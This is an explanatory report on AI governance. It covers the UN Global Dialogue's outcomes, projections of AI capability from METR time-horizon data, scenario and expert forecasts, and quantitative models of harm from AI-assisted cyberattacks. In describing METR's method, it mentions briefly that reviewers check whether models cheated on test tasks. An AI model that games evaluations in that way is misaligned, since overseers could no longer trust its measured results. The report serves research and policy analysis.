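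Counts of the Global Dialogue's participants differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, gives more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries. By either count, the Global Dialogue was much too large for the kind of questioning that took place in the Structured Expert Dialogue.

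Before the UN Global Dialogue opened, its organisers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a copy of the UN's press release, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. A panel that wants governments to read about loss of control may therefore also have to write about data centres and training.

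#### What governments wanted

Many governments' statements reflected these priorities. India's minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, wanted developing countries to have a real say in decisions about AI and said they could not take part properly until they had more capacity, according to NDTV's *India Calls for Human-Centric, Inclusive AI Governance at UN Global Dialogue*. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, argued for international cooperation because AI may develop "faster than any of us realize", according to the transcript in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

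EJIL: Talk! compared the written statements and found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 in New York only weeks earlier, so a country's own position can differ considerably from its group's. EJIL: Talk! suggested that governments might make commitments on only one recurring subject, access to AI.

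In February, five months before the Global Dialogue's first session, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that the Trump administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI. He also accused the Dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear", according to Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'*.

#### What came out of it

The outcome was a summary by the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw "emerging convergence" on four points: AI has great promise and wide-ranging effects, countries have very unequal access to it, human rights and especially children need protection, and nobody can govern AI alone. These points contain no figures, deadlines or commitments, and governments could have agreed to all four without the Panel's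 report.

Officials and commentators nevertheless made large claims. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) credits the Panel with moving AI governance from competing opinions to a consensus based on evidence, but the university published this on the day the Dialogue opened, before governments had discussed the report there. *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (Wang and Chen, 2026), an article for China's state news agency Xinhua, calls the report an important reference for the discussions. It also reports that Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the Panel, told the meeting that China was systematically helping developing countries build AI capacity through the UN. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, which is harder to believe when a member praises their own government.

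Some evidence suggests that people used the report. The UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records that Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, cited it to journalists when she called for more investment in countries' ability to assess AI. But she had favoured global cooperation on AI before the report came out, so she was using it to support a view she already held, which is the weakest kind of influence.

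Outsiders were cautiously positive. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) summarises a meeting of policy specialists on 23 July. Some thought the Panel's report had helped the UN look beyond capacity-building to safety and security. They also thought that different international forums were starting to describe AI risks in similar terms, partly because of this report and the AI Safety Report. Others found the Geneva discussions abstract. A shared list of risks would be a modest but real achievement, and comparing government statements from before and after the reports would make it easier to confirm.

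At another UN meeting in Geneva that week, Baerbock said that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). She also urged governments to protect children from AI without waiting for a global framework (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

Governments could question the Panel properly about its first full report at the second session, in May 2027, if the organisers gave them more than an hour and circulated the text well in advance. More than 500 of the written submissions asked for the process to continue, but according to the Brookings summary, the General Assembly has so far mandated only this one further session.

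## How far can AI capabilities be projected?

The negotiators who used RAINS began with an estimate of how much sulphur each country would emit. The counterpart for AI is an estimate of capability, or what AI systems will be able to do. Calculating how much harm a given capability causes is a separate step, but it requires an assumption about how capable the systems will be, just as calculating future warming requires an assumed path for emissions.

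Emissions are easier to project than AI capabilities because a tonne of sulphur in 2030 is the same as a tonne in 1980. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those on a thermometer. If one model raises the best score on a test from 50% to 60% and the next raises it to 70%, the second improvement may be much larger, because the remaining questions may be harder. Forecasters therefore have to project something related to capability instead, often the length of the tasks a model can complete.

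### How METR measures the time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its results, explains the procedure. METR first pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and relies on estimates. The AI model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check whether it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the length of a task to the model's chance of success. One way to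 write this curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. A model with a horizon of 12 hours and a *b* of 1 has an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 48-hour one.

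The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies a lot among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Officials therefore can't predict from the horizon alone which tasks a model will fail.

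### From 12 hours to a month of work

In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic. Suppose a government wants to know when a model will be able to do a month's work, or about 167 hours. The horizon has to double this many times:

log₂(167 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.8

The date when AI reaches a time horizon of 167 hours depends on how long each doubling takes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, at which rate AI would reach 167 hours in about 11 months, in January 2027. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months, which would move the date to May 2027. With a doubling time of 207 days, close to the seven months that METR's original paper found for the period since 2019, it would take 26 months,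 until April 2028.

These doubling times were fitted to different periods and versions of the data. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR used a larger set of tasks but re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the earlier version, partly because some were no longer available. It also calculated the 89-day doubling time before March 2026, when it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Someone who thinks the pace of progress changed permanently in 2024 will prefer the shorter period, but it contains fewer models, so each one has more influence on the result.

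The starting point is uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The table shows how many months it would take to reach 167 hours from each of these values.

| Doubling time | From 5.3 hours | From 12 hours | From 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| 4 months | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 207 days | 34 | 26 | 9 |

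The dates run from June 2026 to December 2028, even though every date is based on the trend continuing smoothly. A panel that published only the middle column would leave out more than half of this range.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For example, if METR overestimates every human time by the same factor, all the horizons are too long but grow at the same rate. A 2.3-fold error would still move the 167-hour date by three and a half months at the fastest rate and eight at the slowest. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

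Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem in data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of 2 minutes, but difficulty rises steadily above that. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's January figures put GPT-4, from March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at 60 minutes. Some of the rapid growth between them may come from the small rise in difficulty up to 30 minutes, which doesn't help models get from 12 hours to 167.

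METR has warned since May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its Time Horizon 1.1 task set, which contains few very long tasks. A forecast of 167 hours is about ten times that limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newer evidence in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, METR has now added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

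### Success on tests and success at work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work, a reading METR itself rejects. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can usually mark, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. METR also bases its human completion times on people who are new to the project. Someone who knows the project may finish much faster, so eight hours on METR's scale can be much less than a day of an experienced employee's work.

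In the November update, performance on easily checked tasks still grew exponentially, according to Newsroom America, citing a report by MIT Technology Review. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise found the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics. Companies can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers automatically, so progress on them may be a poor guide to how well models can, for example, plan a biological attack or manage a hospital.

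Data from inside AI companies make the gap look even larger. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Naam's comparison is useful, but it mixes two ways of timing tasks. By his account, an expert in a field may be up to ten times faster than the skilled programmers METR times. If so, this difference alone could reduce the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to about threefold. He also adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for impossible requests and faulty tools, and he estimated the horizons from a general capability index instead of measuring them.

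If the gap between benchmark and real-world horizons were fixed, even a hundredfold gap would delay real-world capabilities by only a little over two years, at four months per doubling. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's real-world horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Four months of data from one company can't settle that, but if the pattern continues, a panel that projected benchmark results would not be projecting real-world capabilities.

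### Scenarios: the OECD's four and AI 2027's one

Scenario writers can avoid choosing a growth rate. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out the four OECD scenarios that appear in the AI Safety Report, which range from stalled to accelerated progress. The researchers drew on expert views and the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, a trial set of scales that compare AI with human abilities. In its summary, the OECD calls all four scenarios plausible and gives no probabilities. The paper doesn't represent the official views of the OECD or its members, so no government has agreed to plan for any of the four.

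The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its five scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off. The scenarios also differ in other ways, including how widely people adopt AI and how far countries cooperate.

Judgements about what to include can matter as much as the underlying evidence. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started with 25 factors, kept nine, and turned those into yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The researchers discarded combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten types, and eventually wrote five scenarios.

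The scenarios leave out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. This is reasonable for planning, but it means that the number of scenarios that end badly is not evidence of how likely a bad outcome is.

In April 2025, by contrast, a small research group called the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a single detailed story. In it, AI fully automates coding and then advances to superintelligence, far beyond human ability, during 2027. The group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had published a similar story in 2021 about the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the earlier story a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of what followed, though the blog's author, Scott Alexander, also helped write AI 2027.

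AI 2027 contains dates and numbers, so people can check its predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project concluded that progress in 2025 had been 58% to 66% as fast as in the story. Progress on a popular test of fixing software bugs was slower than the group had predicted. Counting every prediction equally gives higher figures, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the group thinks this is a worse indicator.

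The group then adjusted the story's dates. In the story, superintelligence develops between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, the same events take about 32 to 51 months, which moves them to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At the time, Kokotajlo's own median forecast for full coding automation was 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was the early 2030s. The story's dates were therefore several years earlier than their best guesses.

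The verdict on AI 2027 also depends on which part of the story people check. By late 2026, the blogger Zvi judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI was speeding up AI research several months ahead of AI 2027's timeline. But Naam finds that the story overestimated the length of real research tasks more than a hundredfold. Nobody can check the OECD's scenarios this way, because almost any result in 2030 will fall between stalled and accelerated progress. That makes them safer for a panel to publish, but the panel will learn less from them.

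### What the experts expected

The third method is to ask experts for probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). For the June 2026 results, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under its demanding definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

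The median answer was an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because these dates are conditional, the overall chance of such agreement by 2050 is closer to 40% (half of 80%) than to 50%.

In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute writes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A panel therefore could not simply adopt the median expert's forecast of next year's test scores. The results don't show that the 2050 forecast for AGI is too late, though, because models could keep doing better than expected on tests and still struggle with much of the work the definition covers.

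*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. So even if the experts all came to agree, about half of the variation would remain. Publishing only the median forecast would leave out both kinds of variation.

Specialists who follow the data closely also make mistakes. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best model at the end of the year would have a time horizon of 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The previous trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she had raised the figure in case progress was speeding up. By early March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative. Zvi reports that another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt,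 expected AI to speed up AI research by 15% to 30% this year, whereas METR later estimated a speedup of about 100% for one company.

The AI Futures Project overestimated AI progress in 2025, while most of the other forecasters underestimated what came afterwards. Because the errors went in both directions, a panel can't correct the next forecast just by moving its date forward. The record of AI forecasts is also much shorter than that of climate projections.

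The methods are also less independent than they look. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the original AI Futures model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much computing it would take to automate coding. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel to forecast the same horizons. If METR's measurements are wrong, the trend, the model and the survey may all share the error, and their agreement could be mistaken for confirmation.

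### Why forecasters with the same data disagree

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI speeds up AI research. If AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more, projections from past trends will underestimate progress. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data to find out whether AI is speeding up research there. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, since October 2025, the scores of the company's models on a capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

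A difference like that compounds quickly. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on a similar index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. If a company's index rises by 15 points a year, the horizon doubles three times in that year and grows eightfold. At 1.9 times that pace, it doubles 5.7 times and grows about 52-fold. Two forecasters who agree about everything up to today can therefore make very different predictions for next year if only one of them thinks the faster pace will last.

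METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), calls that share very uncertain. METR also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, but companies also spend on staff and experiments, so both findings could be partly right.

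Supply limits are another source of disagreement. *METR Time Horizons* argues that recent progress depended on reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers, and that this training was easy to expand while it used little computing power. If the training takes 1% of a company's computing budget, the company can increase it tenfold by spending 9% more. If it takes half, the same increase requires 5.5 times the budget. The post therefore predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it isn't confident about that.

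Past data do little to show whether AI capabilities will keep growing exponentially or level off, because the early part of a curve that later flattens looks almost the same as an exponential. METR prefers an exponential curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. Anyone who expects capabilities to level off has to argue from limits on chips, electricity or money.

Forecasters also use different milestones. Automating a company's programming is much easier than outperforming top professionals in every office job, which explains part of the gap between the AI Futures Project's dates and the expert panel's 2050. But even forecasts for similar milestones change a lot. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, written after the METR report, Zvi puts the chance of a superintelligence that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%, and presents this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project.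 Earlier in the year, the project's two leading forecasters had expected that even full coding automation would arrive no sooner than 2029.

Finally, people may slow AI down on purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while US President Donald Trump and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. A projection can give dates both with and without a slowdown. If all progress stopped for six months, the January 2027 date in the worked example would move to July. If companies stopped training new models but kept improving their methods, they might make up some of the lost time afterwards. Surveys could collect two dates from each expert, one assuming a pause and one assuming none, so that governments could see how much of the disagreement is about technology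 and how much is about what governments will do.

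## How is harm from AI estimated in numbers?

A government could not work out how much damage to prepare for from a forecast of AI capabilities alone, even a perfect one. If a new AI model finds software flaws twice as fast as the last one, cyberattacks might do twice as much damage. The damage might also hardly change, because criminals may already know of more flaws than they have time to exploit, or because software companies may use the same model to repair their products first.

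Researchers estimate how much harm an AI capability could cause by building a risk model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into scenario building and risk estimation. In scenario building, modellers set out the steps by which a capability could lead to harm.

A benchmark score is only one input to this calculation. A score on a hacking test measures what an AI model can do in the test, but not how many criminals will use the model, whom they will attack, how well the victims defend themselves or what a successful attack costs. Two countries whose criminals use the same AI model can face very different risks if one has much better-protected hospitals.

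The approach comes largely from nuclear power. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces it to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which American experts estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure by breaking it down into smaller events. Engineers know roughly how often a pump or valve fails, but nobody has comparable records for AI-assisted attacks, so AI researchers have to rely much more on judgement.

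### The basic formula

For harm that people cause on purpose, the simplest risk model has three terms:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

In an invented example, criminals try a type of cyberattack 200 times a year, and each success costs the victim $2 million. Each attack has five steps, such as getting into a network and stealing data, and fails if any step fails. If the steps are independent, the chance that an attack succeeds is the five steps' chances of success multiplied together.

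| Chance of success at each step | Chance that the attack succeeds | Successes per year | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 6 | $12.5 million |
| 0.6 | 7.8% | 16 | $31 million |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 34 | $67 million |

Few experts could tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance. But if an attack has five steps, using 70% instead of 60% for each step more than doubles the estimated harm. With ten steps, the estimate rises almost fivefold. Breaking an attack into smaller steps makes each one easier to think about, but a consistent error can then compound over more steps.

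### The scenario-based method

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) turns this formula into a procedure for estimating how much harm AI adds. It splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year, because AI could attract new criminals as well as speed up existing ones.

The researchers begin by choosing scenarios. Each one combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. Existing lists of these types give 560 combinations, far too many to model, so the researchers drop the implausible ones and favour attacks that have been common in the past. They admit that this biases the selection against entirely new kinds of attack.

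Next, they estimate a baseline, which is the harm each scenario would cause if attackers had no useful AI. They base it on crime statistics, incident reports and past cases, and ask a specialist to check the result. In one trial, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the trial involved only one reviewer.

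The hardest part is estimating uplift, the increase in an attacker's success or output that comes from using AI. Murray and colleagues use expert elicitation for this. They choose a benchmark, rank its tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, they ask experts questions such as how likely a criminal group is to succeed at a given step of the attack if it has an AI model that can reliably do that task but none harder. The answers link test results to the terms of the formula, so when a company releases a new AI model, modellers can get an estimate from its test results without asking the experts again.

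For each question, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group, and then answer again. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence, but it is slow. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and crime, and there are few such people.

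### Combining uncertain answers

Modellers combine the experts' ranges using Monte Carlo simulation, because multiplying only the best guesses would discard most of the information in those ranges. In each draw, a computer randomly picks a value for every term from its range and calculates the harm. After many draws, the modellers have a distribution of possible results. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) lists what they can read from such a distribution, including the chance that the loss exceeds some limit and the average loss in the worst cases.

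The result also depends on whether the values in a draw move together. In the invented example, a chance of 0.6 at every step gave an expected harm of $31 million. Now suppose that all five steps depend on how useful the AI model is to criminals, and nobody knows that yet. The chance of success is either 0.4 at every step or 0.8 at every step, and the two cases are equally likely. The average per step is still 0.6, but the harm is different:

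- If the chance is 0.4, an attack succeeds 1% of the time, and the expected harm is about $4 million.
- If the chance is 0.8, an attack succeeds 33% of the time, and the expected harm is about $131 million.

The average of these is about $68 million, more than twice the earlier figure. Someone who assumed that the steps were independent would have missed more than half of the expected harm, even with the right average for every step. They would also have missed that the problem is either small or large, with harm far from $68 million in both cases.

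The same thing can happen when modellers combine experts. Suppose one expert gives every step a 0.4 chance of success and another gives every step 0.8. If the modellers average the answers at each step, or pick an expert separately for each step, they get $31 million. If they take all five answers in a draw from the same expert, they get $68 million. Murray and colleagues use this last method, so their results preserve this kind of disagreement. They also ask experts for the chance of each step assuming the attacker has completed the previous one.

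They leave out another connection, which is that easier attacks probably attract more attackers. If criminals in the example made 100 attempts a year in the 0.4 case and 300 in the 0.8 case, the average would still be 200, but expected harm would rise from $68 million to about $99 million.

Assuming that events are independent can make an estimate too high as well as too low. If an attacker has two independent ways into a network, each with a 50% chance of working, at least one will work 75% of the time. But if the same security team guards both, the two attempts may well succeed or fail together, and the chance is then closer to 50%. Modellers therefore have to find out how the events are connected before they can tell whether their estimate is too high or too low. Touzet and colleagues complain that published work on AI risk tends to neglect this.

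### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It measured harm in dollars and measured AI capability with two sets of 40 hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench.

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate uplift, and nine agreed. Each expert had to answer about 50 questions in two rounds for just one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, so the researchers estimated uplift in the other eight with simulated experts only. They instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as each of five invented cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert looked through the answers for implausible values.

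In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of October 2025 increased the expected harm. The estimated harm would be even higher if AI could do every task in the two benchmarks. The researchers found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped skilled or unskilled attackers more, and no single term of the formula explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, which is possible. But the researchers found another cause in how the simulated experts gave their ranges. Some baseline ranges were lopsided, with a small chance of very high values that pulled up the average. The simulated experts often replaced these with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. This lowers the average even if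 the best guess stays the same, so part of the drop may have nothing to do with AI.

Humans and simulated experts both made estimates for the ransomware scenario for small companies, so their results can be compared directly. On probabilities, the simulated experts were within 6% of the humans on average and never more than 15% away. On quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, they were up to 70% lower. Errors in the same direction compound when the estimates are multiplied, so the totals could differ by more than a factor of ten. For example, if the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each 70% too low, the total would be 97% too low.

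The simulated experts' close match on probabilities is therefore not very reassuring. They also sometimes gave less uplift to an AI model that could do a harder task than to one limited to easier tasks, which makes no sense under the rules of the exercise. Humans made similar mistakes. One gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently overlooking the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

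Other simplifications affect all nine scenarios. The researchers assumed that attackers could use the AI models without any safeguards, and that defenders would not improve their security in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates. The researchers also think the method underestimates rare but enormous losses, because experts find it hard to include them in an average. These errors may partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out exactly.

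Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and consider the study more useful for comparing risks. They are right, because the evidence that AI increases the harm in most of the scenarios comes largely from a language model's opinions about language models. However, they published enough detail for others to see which opinions matter.

### Has the risk crossed a limit?

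A government may not need a precise estimate of expected harm if it only wants to know whether the harm is intolerable. Under the simplest kind of risk threshold in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a company whose estimated risk exceeds the limit must add safety measures until the estimate falls below it.

AI companies mostly set their limits by capability instead. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the limits companies had published for cyberattacks. Most depend on words such as "meaningful" or "significant" that the companies don't define, and treat an AI model as either past the limit or safe. A few contain numbers. The AI company Magic counts a tenfold drop in the cost of certain attacks as critical. OpenAI proposed a limit based on doubling an attacker's productivity but later removed it.

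Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that a limit has been crossed. In the network, arrows between uncertain events show which events affect the probability of others. When new evidence arrives about one event, a computer recalculates the probabilities of the rest.

A small invented network has three nodes: whether a new AI model seriously helps criminals, whether it fails a safety test, and whether yearly damage from some type of attack exceeds a limit of $1 billion. Experts think there is a 20% chance that the AI model seriously helps. If it does, there is a 70% chance that damage will exceed the limit, and if it doesn't, there is a 10% chance. Before the test, the chance of exceeding the limit is

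0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 22%

The test isn't perfect. Of the AI models that seriously help criminals, 90% fail it, but so do 30% of those that don't. Suppose this one fails. The chance that it seriously helps criminals is now

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

After the failed test, the chance of exceeding the limit also rises, to about 36%. Under a yes-or-no rule, officials would have to treat the failed test as proof of danger or ignore it. With the network, they can treat it as fairly weak evidence. They still have to decide whether a 36% chance is too high.

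Modellers can also give an expert's opinion a definite weight. For example, an expert might estimate that criminals succeed at some step 30% of the time, and be about as confident as if she had seen ten cases. If researchers then observe 12 successes in 20 real attempts, they can add her three imaginary successes in ten cases, which gives 15 successes in 30 cases, or 50%. Her opinion counts for less as real data accumulates.

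Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network to combine their estimates, so the two methods differ more in the questions they address than in their mathematics. In both, the number of probabilities can grow very quickly, because a yes-or-no event that depends on ten others may need 1,024 of them, one for each combination. The arrows in the network also can't form a loop, so it is awkward to represent a contest where successful attacks lead to better defences and those defences lead to different attacks. Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to start with fairly small networks that answer narrow questions. They illustrate the idea with phishing but do not propose a definitive threshold.

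### Bands instead of exact figures

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has assessors place each harm in broad bands of likelihood and severity. This may be more honest than asking for exact figures if nobody can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance. A band can cover an order of magnitude, such as $10 million to $100 million. All three figures in the table of invented cyberattacks fall into that band, and so does the $68 million from the shared uncertainty.

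For likelihood, they suggest a short chain of questions, which Murray and colleagues summarise as a formula:

probability of a harmful scenario = probability that the capability exists × probability that someone misuses it if it exists × probability that harm follows if they do

An estimate with only three terms leaves less room for errors to compound than a model with ten steps, but a band hides differences that matter. For example, a security measure that cut expected harm from $60 million to $30 million would be well worth $5 million a year, but the harm would stay in the same band.

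Wisakanto and colleagues accept less precision to cover more risks. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their assessors take one feature of an AI system at a time, such as its ability to plan, imagine it at the highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm would become possible. They consider harm from a system that performs a useful task badly, as well as from one that is good at a dangerous task.

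This makes the method easier to apply to accidents and loss of control, where there may be no criminal attempts to count. Murray and colleagues believe their own method can also cover loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. A baseline without AI also means little for a harm that requires AI. They don't claim their method works for slower, more diffuse harms such as unemployment.

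Governments already use bands for other dangers. Touzet and colleagues give the example of Britain's National Risk Register, which places threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks on a single grid of likelihood and impact. A minister can use the grid to compare threats without knowing the exact probability of each.

### What the models can already do

Risk models are more reliable for comparing security measures than for predicting total harm. Suppose a company can afford only one of two measures against an attack. The first would lower the attacker's chance of success at an easy step from 0.9 to 0.6, and the second would lower it at a difficult step from 0.3 to 0.15. The second would cut the expected harm by half and the first by only a third, even though the first lowers the chance of success by twice as many percentage points.

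This ranking is the same whether criminals make 200 attempts a year or 20,000, and whether a success costs $2 million or $2 billion, because those numbers affect both measures equally. The company can choose sensibly even if its estimate of the total is wrong by a factor of a thousand. But it must correctly judge how effective each measure would be and whether attackers would find a way around it.

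The models also help people find out what they disagree about. Two experts who expect $12.5 million and $67 million of damage may find that they agree on the number of attempts and the cost of a successful one, and differ only on whether the chance of success at each step is 0.5 or 0.7. They can then look for evidence on that point.

Modellers can use the same information to decide what to study next. In the cyber study, the human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. Better statistics on how many criminals carry out such attacks and how much the attacks cost might therefore improve the estimates more than another hacking test for AI models would.

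Setting limits on total harm requires more accurate risk models, because the absolute figures have to be roughly right. In aviation, US rules require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, according to Murray and colleagues. Aircraft makers can work towards such a figure because they design each part and know how it fails. Even so, Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including aviation and nuclear power, demand firm guarantees as well as probabilities for the events they consider unacceptable. AI developers can't yet give such guarantees, because they train their models instead of designing them part by part, and nobody can prove how a trained model will behave in every situation.

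## Can estimates of AI harm be checked?

An insurer can test a flood model by comparing its past estimates with records of actual floods. Nobody can test a model of AI catastrophe this way, because no such catastrophe has happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, published in 2026 after a workshop with 22 experts, explains that nobody can show a risk model is right without testing it, but people build such models to avoid the events that would test them. Developers of the two leading methods helped write the paper, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

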